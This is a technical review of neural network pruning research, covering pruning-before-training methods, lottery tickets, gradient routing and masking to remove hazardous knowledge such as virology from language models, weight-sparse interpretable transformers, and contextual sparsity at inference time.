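Magnitude pruning works before training because of how researchers draw the starting weights. They usually give smaller weights to layers whose neurons have more inputs, so that activations keep a similar size throughout the network. Under a common rule, the standard deviation is √(2/k) for a neuron with k inputs, which is about 0.18 for 64 inputs and 0.04 for 1,024. Deleting every weight smaller than 0.05 then removes about 22% of the layer with 64 inputs per neuron and 74% of the layer with 1,024. Within a layer, a weight's random size is unrelated to how much it matters, but the differences in scale between layers determine how much is removed from each. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same standard deviation, magnitude pruning did no better than random deletion.

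They then tested whether the other methods also depended only on these proportions. If SNIP keeps 300 of 1,000 weights in one layer and 50 of 1,000 in another, shuffling its mask within each layer still keeps 300 and 50 weights, but chooses which ones at random. Shuffling never lowered accuracy for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or magnitude pruning before training, and sometimes raised it. It lowered accuracy for magnitude pruning after training.

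Frankle and colleagues also kept each mask and drew new random starting weights. Again, the masks chosen before training worked just as well, while those chosen after training worked less well. The SNIP paper describes its score as a way to find important connections, but these results suggest that the score is useful only for choosing what percentage of connections to keep in each layer.

The checks also exposed specific faults in two of the scores:

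- GraSP worked equally well when Frankle and colleagues reversed its ranking and kept the weights it would have deleted. This casts doubt on the idea that the method works by preserving a large gradient.
- SynFlow deleted many whole neurons. At the highest sparsity where pruning after training kept full accuracy, it removed 52% of the neurons in VGG-16, compared with SNIP's 11%. Once a neuron loses an outgoing weight, fewer paths run through its incoming weights, so they score lower and SynFlow is more likely to delete them next. Shuffling the mask spread the deletions more evenly, which may be why it improved accuracy on two of the ResNets at extreme sparsities.

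Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while before pruning, to find out whether the problem lay in the scores or in applying them so early. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all improved with more training, and shuffling their masks began to lower accuracy. Random pruning didn't improve, so the gain came from better choices of what to prune rather than from the extra training.

The improvement was slow, however. On ResNet-20, magnitude pruning matched the accuracy of a lottery ticket rewound to step 1,000 only when applied at step 25,000. On ResNet-18, it matched a ticket rewound to step 1,000 only when applied at step 36,000. A good mask for the early weights therefore existed long before their sizes or gradients were enough to identify it.

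### An information limit on early masks

Kumar and colleagues propose a theoretical reason for this delay in *No Free Prune*, based on their idea that information in a mask can make up for deleted parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they define the effective parameter count as

p_eff = E[number of weights kept] + I(m; D),

where I(m; D) is the mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, or how many bits the mask reveals about the data. For a SynFlow mask, which depends only on the starting weights, it is zero.

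If a network has a million weights and the mask keeps 5% of them, the mutual information is at most

1,000,000 × (0.05 log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 log₂(1/0.95)) ≈ 286,000 bits.

The effective count is then 50,000 for a mask chosen without data, and up to about 336,000 for one chosen with data.

Kumar and colleagues use this count to extend a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke called the Law of Robustness. Suppose there are n training examples with d numbers each, and their labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the network's mean squared error on these examples is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

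Lip(f) ≥ c ε √(nd / p_eff),

where c is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. Lip(f) is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. A smooth network has a low one.

The proof starts from the fact that a network can get its error below the noise level only by fitting some of the noise, so its outputs must correlate with the noise in the training labels. A smooth function chosen without looking at the data would have almost no such correlation. How strongly a learned function can correlate with the noise depends on its steepness and on how much information it takes from the data, which must be stored in the mask or the weights it keeps. A network with few effective parameters can therefore fit the noise only by changing steeply. In the example, increasing the effective parameter count from 50,000 to 336,000 reduces the minimum steepness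 by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6.

The theorem holds for any way of choosing the mask and weights, even trying every possible mask on the data, because that search creates mutual information. But it assumes that the labels contain noise, that the network fits some of it, and that the inputs come from distributions that are high-dimensional in a technical sense. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to recent large language models, which see each piece of text only once in training and so don't fit the noise.

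The theorem also doesn't prove that pruning before training must fail. For that, Kumar and colleagues rely on three further claims that they consider plausible but don't prove:

- Masks from trained networks have high mutual information with the data. The 286,000 bits are an upper limit, and nobody has measured how close a real mask comes to it.
- Masks from methods such as SNIP and GraSP have little, even though these methods use a sample of data.
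- A network has to fit its training data smoothly to do well on new data.

The shuffling results support the second claim, at least for the information that helps. If SNIP's useful output is one percentage per layer, then in a network with 16 layers and a million weights it is at most 16 × 20 = 320 bits, because each percentage corresponds to a whole number of weights, and 20 bits can specify any whole number up to a million.

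With the constants ignored, the theorem also doesn't give a sparsity at which pruning before training must fail. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, so nd is about 193 billion. Even the unpruned ResNet-50 works well with thousands of times fewer parameters, just over 23 million. The result is more useful for comparing two masks of the same sparsity than for setting a minimum size.

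Mutual information is too hard to measure in all but tiny networks, so Kumar and colleagues tested how much noise sparse networks could memorize. At equal sparsity, networks with masks from pruning during or after training memorized more of a noisy training set than those with masks from SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. In another test, a network's correlation with the noise in its labels grew as it trained and fell after each round of pruning. Both results fit the theory, but neither test measured the information in the mask.

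### Tickets that survive shuffling

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found networks in which masks from trained networks kept most of their advantage after being shuffled within layers. Shuffling destroys nearly all the information in a mask, so the lost information doesn't explain most of the advantage in those networks.

Researchers ran up to 20 rounds of the lottery ticket procedure on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and on ViT-tiny, a small transformer for images. The networks classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The researchers tested ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, which store a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. In the two convolutional networks, tickets with shuffled layers or redrawn weights came close to the accuracy of the original ticket,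 although the original remained best. In the transformer, either change lowered accuracy considerably. Giving every layer the same sparsity removed the advantage in all three networks.

Rewinding may explain the difference from Frankle and colleagues' results. Kuhn and colleagues reset the weights to their original random values, and Frankle and colleagues had already noted that tickets reset this far are less accurate and insensitive to shuffling. In these convolutional networks, the original procedure may therefore find little more than good layer proportions. That would limit the explanation in *No Free Prune*, because a few hundred bits would be enough for most of the benefit.

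This is part of an older dispute over whether pruned networks need their original starting weights. Frankle and Carbin published the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that another paper at the same conference found that pruned networks did just as well with new random starting weights. That paper removed whole filters (groups of weights in convolutional networks) and used a high learning rate, while Frankle and Carbin removed single weights and mostly used much lower rates. Later work found that with a low learning rate, the final weights stay correlated with the starting ones. The starting values may therefore matter most in networks whose weights change little during training.

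Kuhn and colleagues found their masks through repeated full training, so the masks aren't advance predictions for the networks that produced them. But the researchers also copied tickets from ordinary networks into Bayesian networks they hadn't yet trained, which did use the tickets as predictions. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the copied tickets did about as well as tickets found in Bayesian networks, but in the transformer they were less accurate than in the ordinary network. One round of training took 13 minutes for the ordinary VGG-11 and 72 minutes for the Bayesian one, so copying tickets saved a lot of computation where it worked.

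### Searching for a mask with the training data

SNIP and GraSP score each weight as if all the others stayed in place. Arora and Teuscher argue that these scores therefore predict the effect of pruning poorly at high sparsity, where many weights are removed together. SNIP is meant to preserve the loss and GraSP the size of the gradient, but on an untrained VGG-16 their masks rarely did so better than masks from simpler methods such as magnitude pruning.

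Their own method, Concrete Ticket Search, looks for a whole mask at once. It first trains the full network briefly, for 7.5 of 160 epochs on ResNet-20, and then freezes the weights. Each weight gets a probability α of staying in the network, and the method adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. Since gradient descent can't work with a mask of zeros and ones, each weight is temporarily multiplied by a number between 0 and 1,

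s = σ((logit(α) + noise) / τ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, logit is its inverse, and τ is set to 2/3. With α at 0.9 and no noise, s is 0.96, so the weight is almost fully present. With α at 0.1, s is 0.04.

The best version of the search favors masks that keep the sparse network's predictions close to the full network's, while a second term pushes the expected number of weights down to the target. When the search ends, the method keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and trains them. The table shows its results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights left. The full network's accuracy is 92.1%.

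| Method | Total training and search (epochs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.3% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, short search | 180 | 79.0% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.6% |

The search gets within a percentage point of the lottery ticket's accuracy with about a tenth of the computation. At 99.3% sparsity, it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the lottery ticket. But all these networks are much less accurate than the full one. Arora and Teuscher concede that their method can't match lottery tickets at sparsities where the tickets keep full accuracy. On ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, it reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the lottery ticket and 74.8% for the full network.

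Shuffling the masks from Concrete Ticket Search lowers accuracy, so the method's choice of individual weights matters. Shuffling also lowered accuracy for a variant that Arora and Teuscher applied to completely untrained weights. Frankle and colleagues had raised the possibility that no method could usefully choose individual weights before training, and the variant's result is good evidence against that.

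The search needs a lot of data and computation. The full version goes through the training data 160 times, as many as ordinary training, and tries out a partly pruned network at every step. The method predicts how well the chosen weights will train, but it has much more information than SNIP because it finds them by search.

*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) looks for strong lottery tickets, which are subnetworks of a random network that perform well without any training of the weights. An older method, edge-popup, gives each frozen weight a score, trains the scores on labelled data and keeps the weights with the highest scores. The user has to choose how many weights to keep in each layer, and in one test accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on that choice.

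Double-scoring removes the need to choose how many weights to keep in each layer. It adds one dummy score for each weight and keeps the top half of the layer's combined scores, so the number of real weights kept depends on how the scores change during training. For example, if a layer has four weights and four dummies, the method keeps the four highest scores. If three of those belong to dummies, only one real weight is kept.

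Christopherson and colleagues tested a network with three hidden layers on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, using 5,000 labelled examples to find the mask. With 90% of the weights removed and the rest still random, double-scoring reached 78.0% accuracy and edge-popup reached 77.7%, so the advantage of double-scoring here is mainly convenience. SNIP and GraSP masks gave about 10%, no better than guessing.

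These experiments support Kumar and colleagues' view that a mask can act as a set of parameters, since only the mask was learned. They provide little evidence about whether we can predict which parameters matter before training, because finding the mask is itself a form of training that uses labelled examples, as ordinary training does.

The differences also almost vanished once Christopherson and colleagues trained the weights. At a requested sparsity of 90%, training raised the accuracy of networks with SNIP and GraSP masks from chance to above 83%. Accuracy with the double-scoring mask rose from 82.5% to 83.4%, even though that mask kept more weights than requested. A mask's accuracy on random weights is therefore a poor predictor of the network's accuracy after training, at least on this fairly easy task.

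### What early training adds

Training may contribute, among other things, the right signs for the weights. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that sparse networks trained from scratch do worse partly because many of their weights have the wrong sign, and that better sign alignment helps to close the gap. A weight that starts at −0.1 but should end at +0.3 has to pass through zero, and in a sparse network it may fail to cross.

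Nittala and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to a final sparsity of 90% with AC/DC, a method that trains the full network for a while and then alternates between sparse phases, which train only the largest weights, and dense phases, which bring the others back. They recorded when each surviving weight last changed sign. Most did not change sign again after the first dense phase. Later changes happened mainly in the other dense phases, when many of the restored weights had large gradients and could grow enough to replace weights in the mask.

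Their own method, ARC, replaces the later dense phases with ones that train only the current weights and a small share of the deleted weights, chosen for their large gradients. They report that it matches AC/DC on two image datasets with less computation. However, ARC doesn't predict a mask before training, because it still begins by training the full network and keeps revising the mask during training.

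A mask may also fail with new starting weights because hidden neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a mask keeps the connections that neuron 1 needs to detect vertical edges and neuron 2 needs to detect horizontal ones. With other starting weights, the two neurons might take on each other's roles, and the mask would fit only if its entries were swapped too. This symmetry could explain some of the harm from redrawing the weights. But matching neurons by role requires training both networks first, so aligning an old mask this way wouldn't avoid dense training.

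*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) examines what a winning ticket preserves in networks small enough to understand completely. The networks learn to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups are on. After training, a neuron that detects a group responds positively to all of the group's four inputs, a pattern Bebchuk and Shavit call a code. They measure a neuron's distance from this code by counting how many of the four responses are negative or too weak.

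Some neurons start close to a code by chance. If the signs of a neuron's four responses are random, all four are right with probability 1/16, and at most one is wrong with probability 5/16. In a layer of 32 neurons, about 10 would start with at most one wrong sign for any given group. A wider network has more of these near matches, which may help explain why large networks contain good tickets.

Bebchuk and Shavit found that winning tickets consist largely of such near matches. Training completes some of them and drops others, and it drops them more often in neurons where several groups compete for space. In one example, they trained a full network to 97.8% accuracy, kept the largest 25% of the weights in its hidden layer, and reset those weights to their starting values. The resulting sparse network was 85.6% accurate before any further training and 96.3% accurate after it. Removing the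 other weights had already completed many of the codes, because each response is a sum over many weights.

They then chose masks using closeness to a code and movement toward it early in training. These masks often did better than ones from established methods such as SNIP and magnitude pruning. So in these small networks, some of what makes a winning ticket can be detected before training or soon after it starts. But measuring the distance to a code requires knowing which four inputs belong together, and the network learns that only through training.

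## Training a network so that a capability sits in chosen parameters

Predicting which parameters a network will come to rely on is hard, but a developer can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing which parameters will hold a capability. For example, to build a language model that writes well but has little information about virology, she can reserve a small share of the parameters for virology, train the model so that virology texts change only that share, and delete those parameters after training.

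For the training to succeed, deleting the reserved parameters should barely change the loss on ordinary text, as in any pruning. It should also raise the loss on virology text to about the level of a model trained without such text.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by factors that depend on the example. A factor of 1 leaves learning unchanged, and a factor of 0 blocks it. The network still uses all its parameters to make predictions.

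To remove a capability, they follow these steps:

1. Label the training examples that teach the capability.
2. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
3. Train the network from scratch. On the labelled examples, reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that mainly the new ones learn.
4. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary examples to repair any general damage.

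A developer who can label the examples could instead leave them out of training, which is called data filtering. Gradient routing is most useful when the labels are incomplete. For example, suppose a network outputs a + b, where b is the reserved weight, both weights start at 0, and the right output on virology examples is 1. If the developer labels only half of these examples, the labelled half raise only b and the unlabelled half raise both weights equally, so b grows twice as fast as a.

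| Method | Final a | Final b | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then delete b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routing with all examples labelled, then delete b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Routing with half labelled, then delete b | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Filtering with half labelled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Filtering fails here because the unlabelled examples are enough to teach the task. With routing, the reserved weight already performs most of the task on those examples, which leaves little error for the other weight to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They saw signs of it in a 303-million-parameter model after routing only the word "California" to one entry of the running total that the layers add to. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely aligned with that entry.

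They then trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. When all were labelled, filtering best resisted retraining on 64 of the stories. In that case, after allowing for general damage, routing did no better than RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a topic. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

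Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The table shows how much the loss rose.

| | Hazardous biology text | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| After ablation | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| After repair on web text and retraining on two biology texts | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The second row supports their conclusion that they had localized virology, and the rise on biology text was almost as large when they left out the 20 routed words. But the ablation alone harmed performance on ordinary text more than on biology text. The neurons were evidently used for ordinary text too, and the rest of the network could take over that function after 32 steps of training.

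### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a project of Anthropic's fellows programme. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The training text fell into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
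| Labelled as biology | active | reserved only |
| Labelled as other subjects | set to zero | all others |
| Unlabelled | active | all |

The method sets the reserved parameters to zero on some of the text, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. It computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the weights change. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients partway through the calculation, which also disturbs learning in the parameters that are supposed to learn.

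Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles (the weak filter) and one also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). The table gives the share of the normal training computation that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

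| Subject | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| Culture, geography, history | 95% | 110% | 115% |

Gradient masking removed the most knowledge of biology and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. On general subjects, it lost the equivalent of 5% of the computation by this measure, though the paper elsewhere gives 6%. The filtered models scored above 100% because they used the computation saved on biology to train on other articles. Gradient masking therefore lost about 14% compared with the weak filter.

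Even before ablation, the complete model predicted biology text only as well as an unfiltered model 15% of the way through training, because so few parameters could learn from the labelled articles. Ablation lowered this to 1%. The complete model's weakness in biology is a drawback for a developer who wants to offer it to vetted biologists. Shilov and colleagues found that letting biology articles update some shared parameters as well made the complete model much better at biology, and ablation still removed most of that ability.

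One experiment tested the effect of missing labels on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. Labels were missing from 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other parameters. If the labelled Spanish had instead been filtered out before training, all of the unlabelled text would have leaked. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

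Real labelling errors may be more harmful than those tested by Shilov and colleagues, who chose the unlabelled text at random. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, and the network may use the reserved parameters less for those documents. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than virology is from medicine.

They also tested how quickly the Wikipedia model could relearn biology by fine-tuning it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched an unfiltered model's.

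| How they had removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning took about two thirds of that amount. Part of this resistance to relearning may arise because the model is slightly weaker in general. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early at the same general loss, and the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages. Users can also still supply the missing information in the prompt after the capability is removed.

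### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP block. The main test, with 800 million parameters, covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A virology text always updates the virology module and updates the shared parameters half the time. The four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

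Ablating modules removed the subjects nearly as well as filtering. The gap on those subjects between the ablated model and an ordinary model of the same size widened as the models grew, but Roland and colleagues note that larger ablated models still did better on them than smaller ones. A developer concerned about misuse needs to know how much the ablated model can still do, because a larger model may show a wider gap and still retain more of the dangerous knowledge.

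LoRA, which trains a small removable set of weights for each subject on top of a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in the main test. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing or when several modules were active together. Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models when the paper appeared.

All these methods work during the original training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge within a model that has already learned it and whose neurons are divided into experts. Hazardous text updates only the designated experts, while general text updates only the original ones, with the designated experts switched off. The method relies on the original experts gradually losing their hazardous knowledge through lack of use, and showing that they have lost it requires more evidence than showing that they never learned it.

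### What ablating a chosen location shows

Choosing the mask before training removes the statistical penalty for searching over many masks. The developer also knows something about how the reserved parameters came to matter, because she controlled which texts could change them. Researchers who look for a capability after training must infer its location, and they can mistake a part that passes information along for the place where the network stores it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that the durability of a removal depended strongly on how the location was found. Cloud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly.

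A successful ablation doesn't show that the capability was only in the reserved parameters. Other parameters can learn it from unlabelled or related text, and a redundant copy may survive. A high loss after ablation is weak evidence that no copy remains, since the ablation may have blocked access to knowledge that is still there. A model can also get a high loss by giving every biology term a very low probability. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the model's overall preference for each token before they measured the loss.

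The relearning test is better evidence, because surviving knowledge should make relearning faster. RMU also raised the loss on biology, but the model recovered within 50 steps of retraining. The model with gradient masking took as long as the strictly filtered one, which suggests that little biology was left elsewhere. A short relearning test is less convincing, and Roland and colleagues retrained their 800-million-parameter models on only about 0.5 million tokens per subject. They expect more data to restore some of the ability even in filtered models.

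Matching a filtered model also doesn't mean the ability is gone. In one of Roland and colleagues' tests on children's stories, a filtered model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 61%. Both models had learned from general text most of what they needed to predict these stories.

### Weight-sparse transformers

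Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set how many weights could be non-zero but let training determine which ones (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if its next update was large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero at the end of training.

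No task has an assigned place in such a model, so Gao and colleagues had to search for circuits after training. They used 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes of their circuits are neurons or single channels, and the edges are the non-zero weights between them.

They gave each node an adjustable number that determines whether it stays active or is mean-ablated. Gradient descent then adjusted these numbers to lower both the task loss and the count of active nodes. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

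The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while ablating only the circuit severely harmed that performance.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes. When Gao and colleagues tested this, the complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their explanation than the ablation alone, because they hadn't used long lists to find the circuit.

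The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Causal scrubbing

Mean ablation tests only one replacement value. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes a stricter test using resample ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with its value on another text. The test makes these replacements wherever the explanation implies that they shouldn't matter. If a neuron is irrelevant to quotation marks, using its value from any other text shouldn't affect how the model handles them. If a neuron represents only the type of mark, its values on any two texts with double marks should be interchangeable.

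For example, suppose a neuron thought to be irrelevant outputs 1 or −1 equally often, and a later neuron disrupts the answer whenever it receives more than 0.5. Mean ablation replaces the first neuron's output with its average, 0, so the circuit looks correct. Resampling replaces it with 1 half the time, which disrupts the answer and shows that the neuron matters.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. Values that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable only for some tasks, and a test that resampled the irrelevant nodes was much harder to pass than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should usually make a circuit look worse, not better. This defence is weak when an optimizer chooses the mask, because the optimizer can search for the rare combinations of unnatural activations that help.

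A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task in which the model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The method can therefore assemble a small circuit for a task that the model had no reason to learn.

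The replication also pruned a model on a task where it had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every pruning prompt had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they couldn't have been using the original model's method.

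These failures concern the pruning method rather than weight-sparse training. The replication also used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. According to the replication, mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the simple choice between "he" and "she".

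## Predicting which parameters a given input needs

Run-time pruning relies on the fact that part of a network can be idle on one input and essential on the next. The idle part may also be a direction in parameter space, meaning a coordinated change to several weights, rather than a single weight. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 1 outputs 2x₁ + x₂. Whenever its two inputs are equal, the output is (2 + 1)x₁, and only the sum of the weights matters. Deleting either weight alone would change the output, but changing the weights to 3 and 0, or to 1.5 and 1.5, would not. The idle direction here is (1, −1), which raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other.

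An experimenter can still split the weights into two pieces, (2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5), and remove one of them. The table shows what each piece contributes to the output.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Full weights (2, 1) | Piece (1.5, 1.5) | Piece (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the input (1, 1), she can delete the piece (0.5, −0.5), and with the input (1, −1), she can delete the piece (1.5, 1.5). Deleting either original weight would change the output in both cases.

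### Free directions in parameter space

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that many of a trained network's parameters play no part in what it computes. They call a network degenerate if many different settings of its parameters produce the same outputs, and they describe three causes:

- Dependent activations: one activation in a layer is always a fixed combination of the others, as when x₁ always equals x₂. Every neuron in the next layer can then trade one weight against another, so a single dependency frees 3,072 directions if the next layer has 3,072 neurons.
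- Ignored outputs: later layers don't respond to some combination of a layer's outputs, so the weights that produce this combination can change. This may hold only for small changes.
- Synchronized neurons: two neurons switch on and off on exactly the same examples. The network can then mix their inputs and undo the mixing in the next layer, which frees two directions for each such pair.

Subtracting the free directions from the number of parameters gives an effective parameter count. Real networks have few perfectly free directions, so Bushnaq and colleagues allow a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings around the trained ones that change the network's outputs by less than ε, measured by mean squared error on the training data. The effective count is

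N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d(log V)/dε.

A weight adds 1 to the count of parameters a network uses if the error grows with the square of the weight's change, and 0 if changing the weight causes no error. For weights between these cases, the contribution can depend on how much error is tolerated. Suppose changing a weight by w causes an error of 0.01w² + w⁴. The weight counts as half a parameter for tolerances well above 0.0001, where the w⁴ term dominates, and as one parameter for tolerances well below that, where the w² term dominates. The number of parameters a network uses is therefore defined only for a chosen tolerance.

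A network with a low effective parameter count can't always be pruned. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, 2 and then 3, only their product matters, so weights of 1 and 6 would work equally well. The pair has a free direction, meaning the weights can change together without changing the output, but setting either weight to zero would block the signal. A direction that is free on the training data can also matter on other data. For example, if a network is trained only on equal inputs, a direction that was free during training can affect its output on (1, −1). Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to reduce this risk by pushing unused directions towards zero.

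Directions in weight space that don't affect a matrix's output on a single input are easy to find. A matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, but a single input produces only 768 outputs, so 589,056 independent directions have no effect on them. Dividing the parameters into pieces in a way that works for all inputs is much harder.

### Contextual sparsity

Engineers avoid this difficulty by using the network's existing heads and neurons. A small predictor chooses which of them to run for each token, a form of run-time pruning known as contextual sparsity. According to *RedKnot* (2026), an early method called Deja Vu relied on the observation that a small set of heads and MLP parameters, different for each input, is enough to approximate the full model's output.

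*Vortex* (2026) describes the saving with the approximation

xW ≈ (x ⊙ σ)W,

where x is the list of activations entering a layer, W is the layer's weight matrix and σ is a mask with one entry for each activation. If σ has a zero in the fifth position, the chip can skip the fifth row of W, which saves both the multiplications and the time needed to fetch those weights from memory. Mixture-of-experts models do the same thing more coarsely, by skipping whole experts.

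The prediction is easiest when idle neurons output exactly zero. In some models, each MLP neuron has a gate that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so the predictor only has to identify which gate inputs will be negative. In *SVDP*, Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026) build such a predictor without training. They approximate the matrix that computes the gate inputs by the product of two much thinner matrices, then calibrate a threshold for skipping a neuron. For a gate matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, which has 45 million entries, two matrices of width 128 would have only 1.9 million in total.

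Serbin and colleagues tested three models in which an average of 90% of the MLP activations were zero. The models generated text up to 1.8 times as fast and lost less than 1% on math and programming benchmarks. The speedup from skipping these neurons is limited because the predictor takes time and the rest of the model still runs in full. For example, if MLP blocks took half the running time, removing 90% of their work would make the model 1.8 times as fast.

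These models were already sparse, which makes them a favourable case. Many language models use a smoother gate, SwiGLU, whose output is rarely exactly zero, so skipping a neuron removes a small contribution. *Continual LLM Upcycling* (2026) cites Sirius, which found that contextual sparsity without training can be fragile on complex generation tasks and added a mechanism to correct the errors. The difference in gates might explain why Serbin and colleagues found so little damage. *Continual LLM Upcycling* adds a small predictor to each MLP block and then continues training the model. The model can then adapt to the skipping, so the predictor succeeds partly because training changes which neurons the model needs.

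A method can also skip a whole operation for one token. In *Leveraging KV Similarity for Online Structured Pruning in LLMs*, Lee, Byeon and colleagues (2025) compare each new token with a running average of earlier ones, using the keys and values that an attention layer computes. If the new token is very similar to the average, they assume it adds little and skip the layer's attention step for it. They apply this mainly to later layers and automatically adjust the similarity threshold to skip the intended share of steps. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with accuracy averaged over seven reasoning tests.

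| | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 69.5% | 11.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, 20% | 68.7% | 13.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, 50% | 65.9% | 29.2 |
| FLAP (one fixed mask), 50% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

At 50%, the method kept much more accuracy than FLAP but was just as bad at predicting text. One possible reason is that it skips nothing during a short warm-up, which may protect short test questions. The 50% counts only attention steps, and the MLP blocks still run in full. Lee and colleagues give the last half of the layers as an example of where to prune. If only those layers were pruned, a 50% target would mean skipping their attention for every token, so there would be no choice left to predict from the input.

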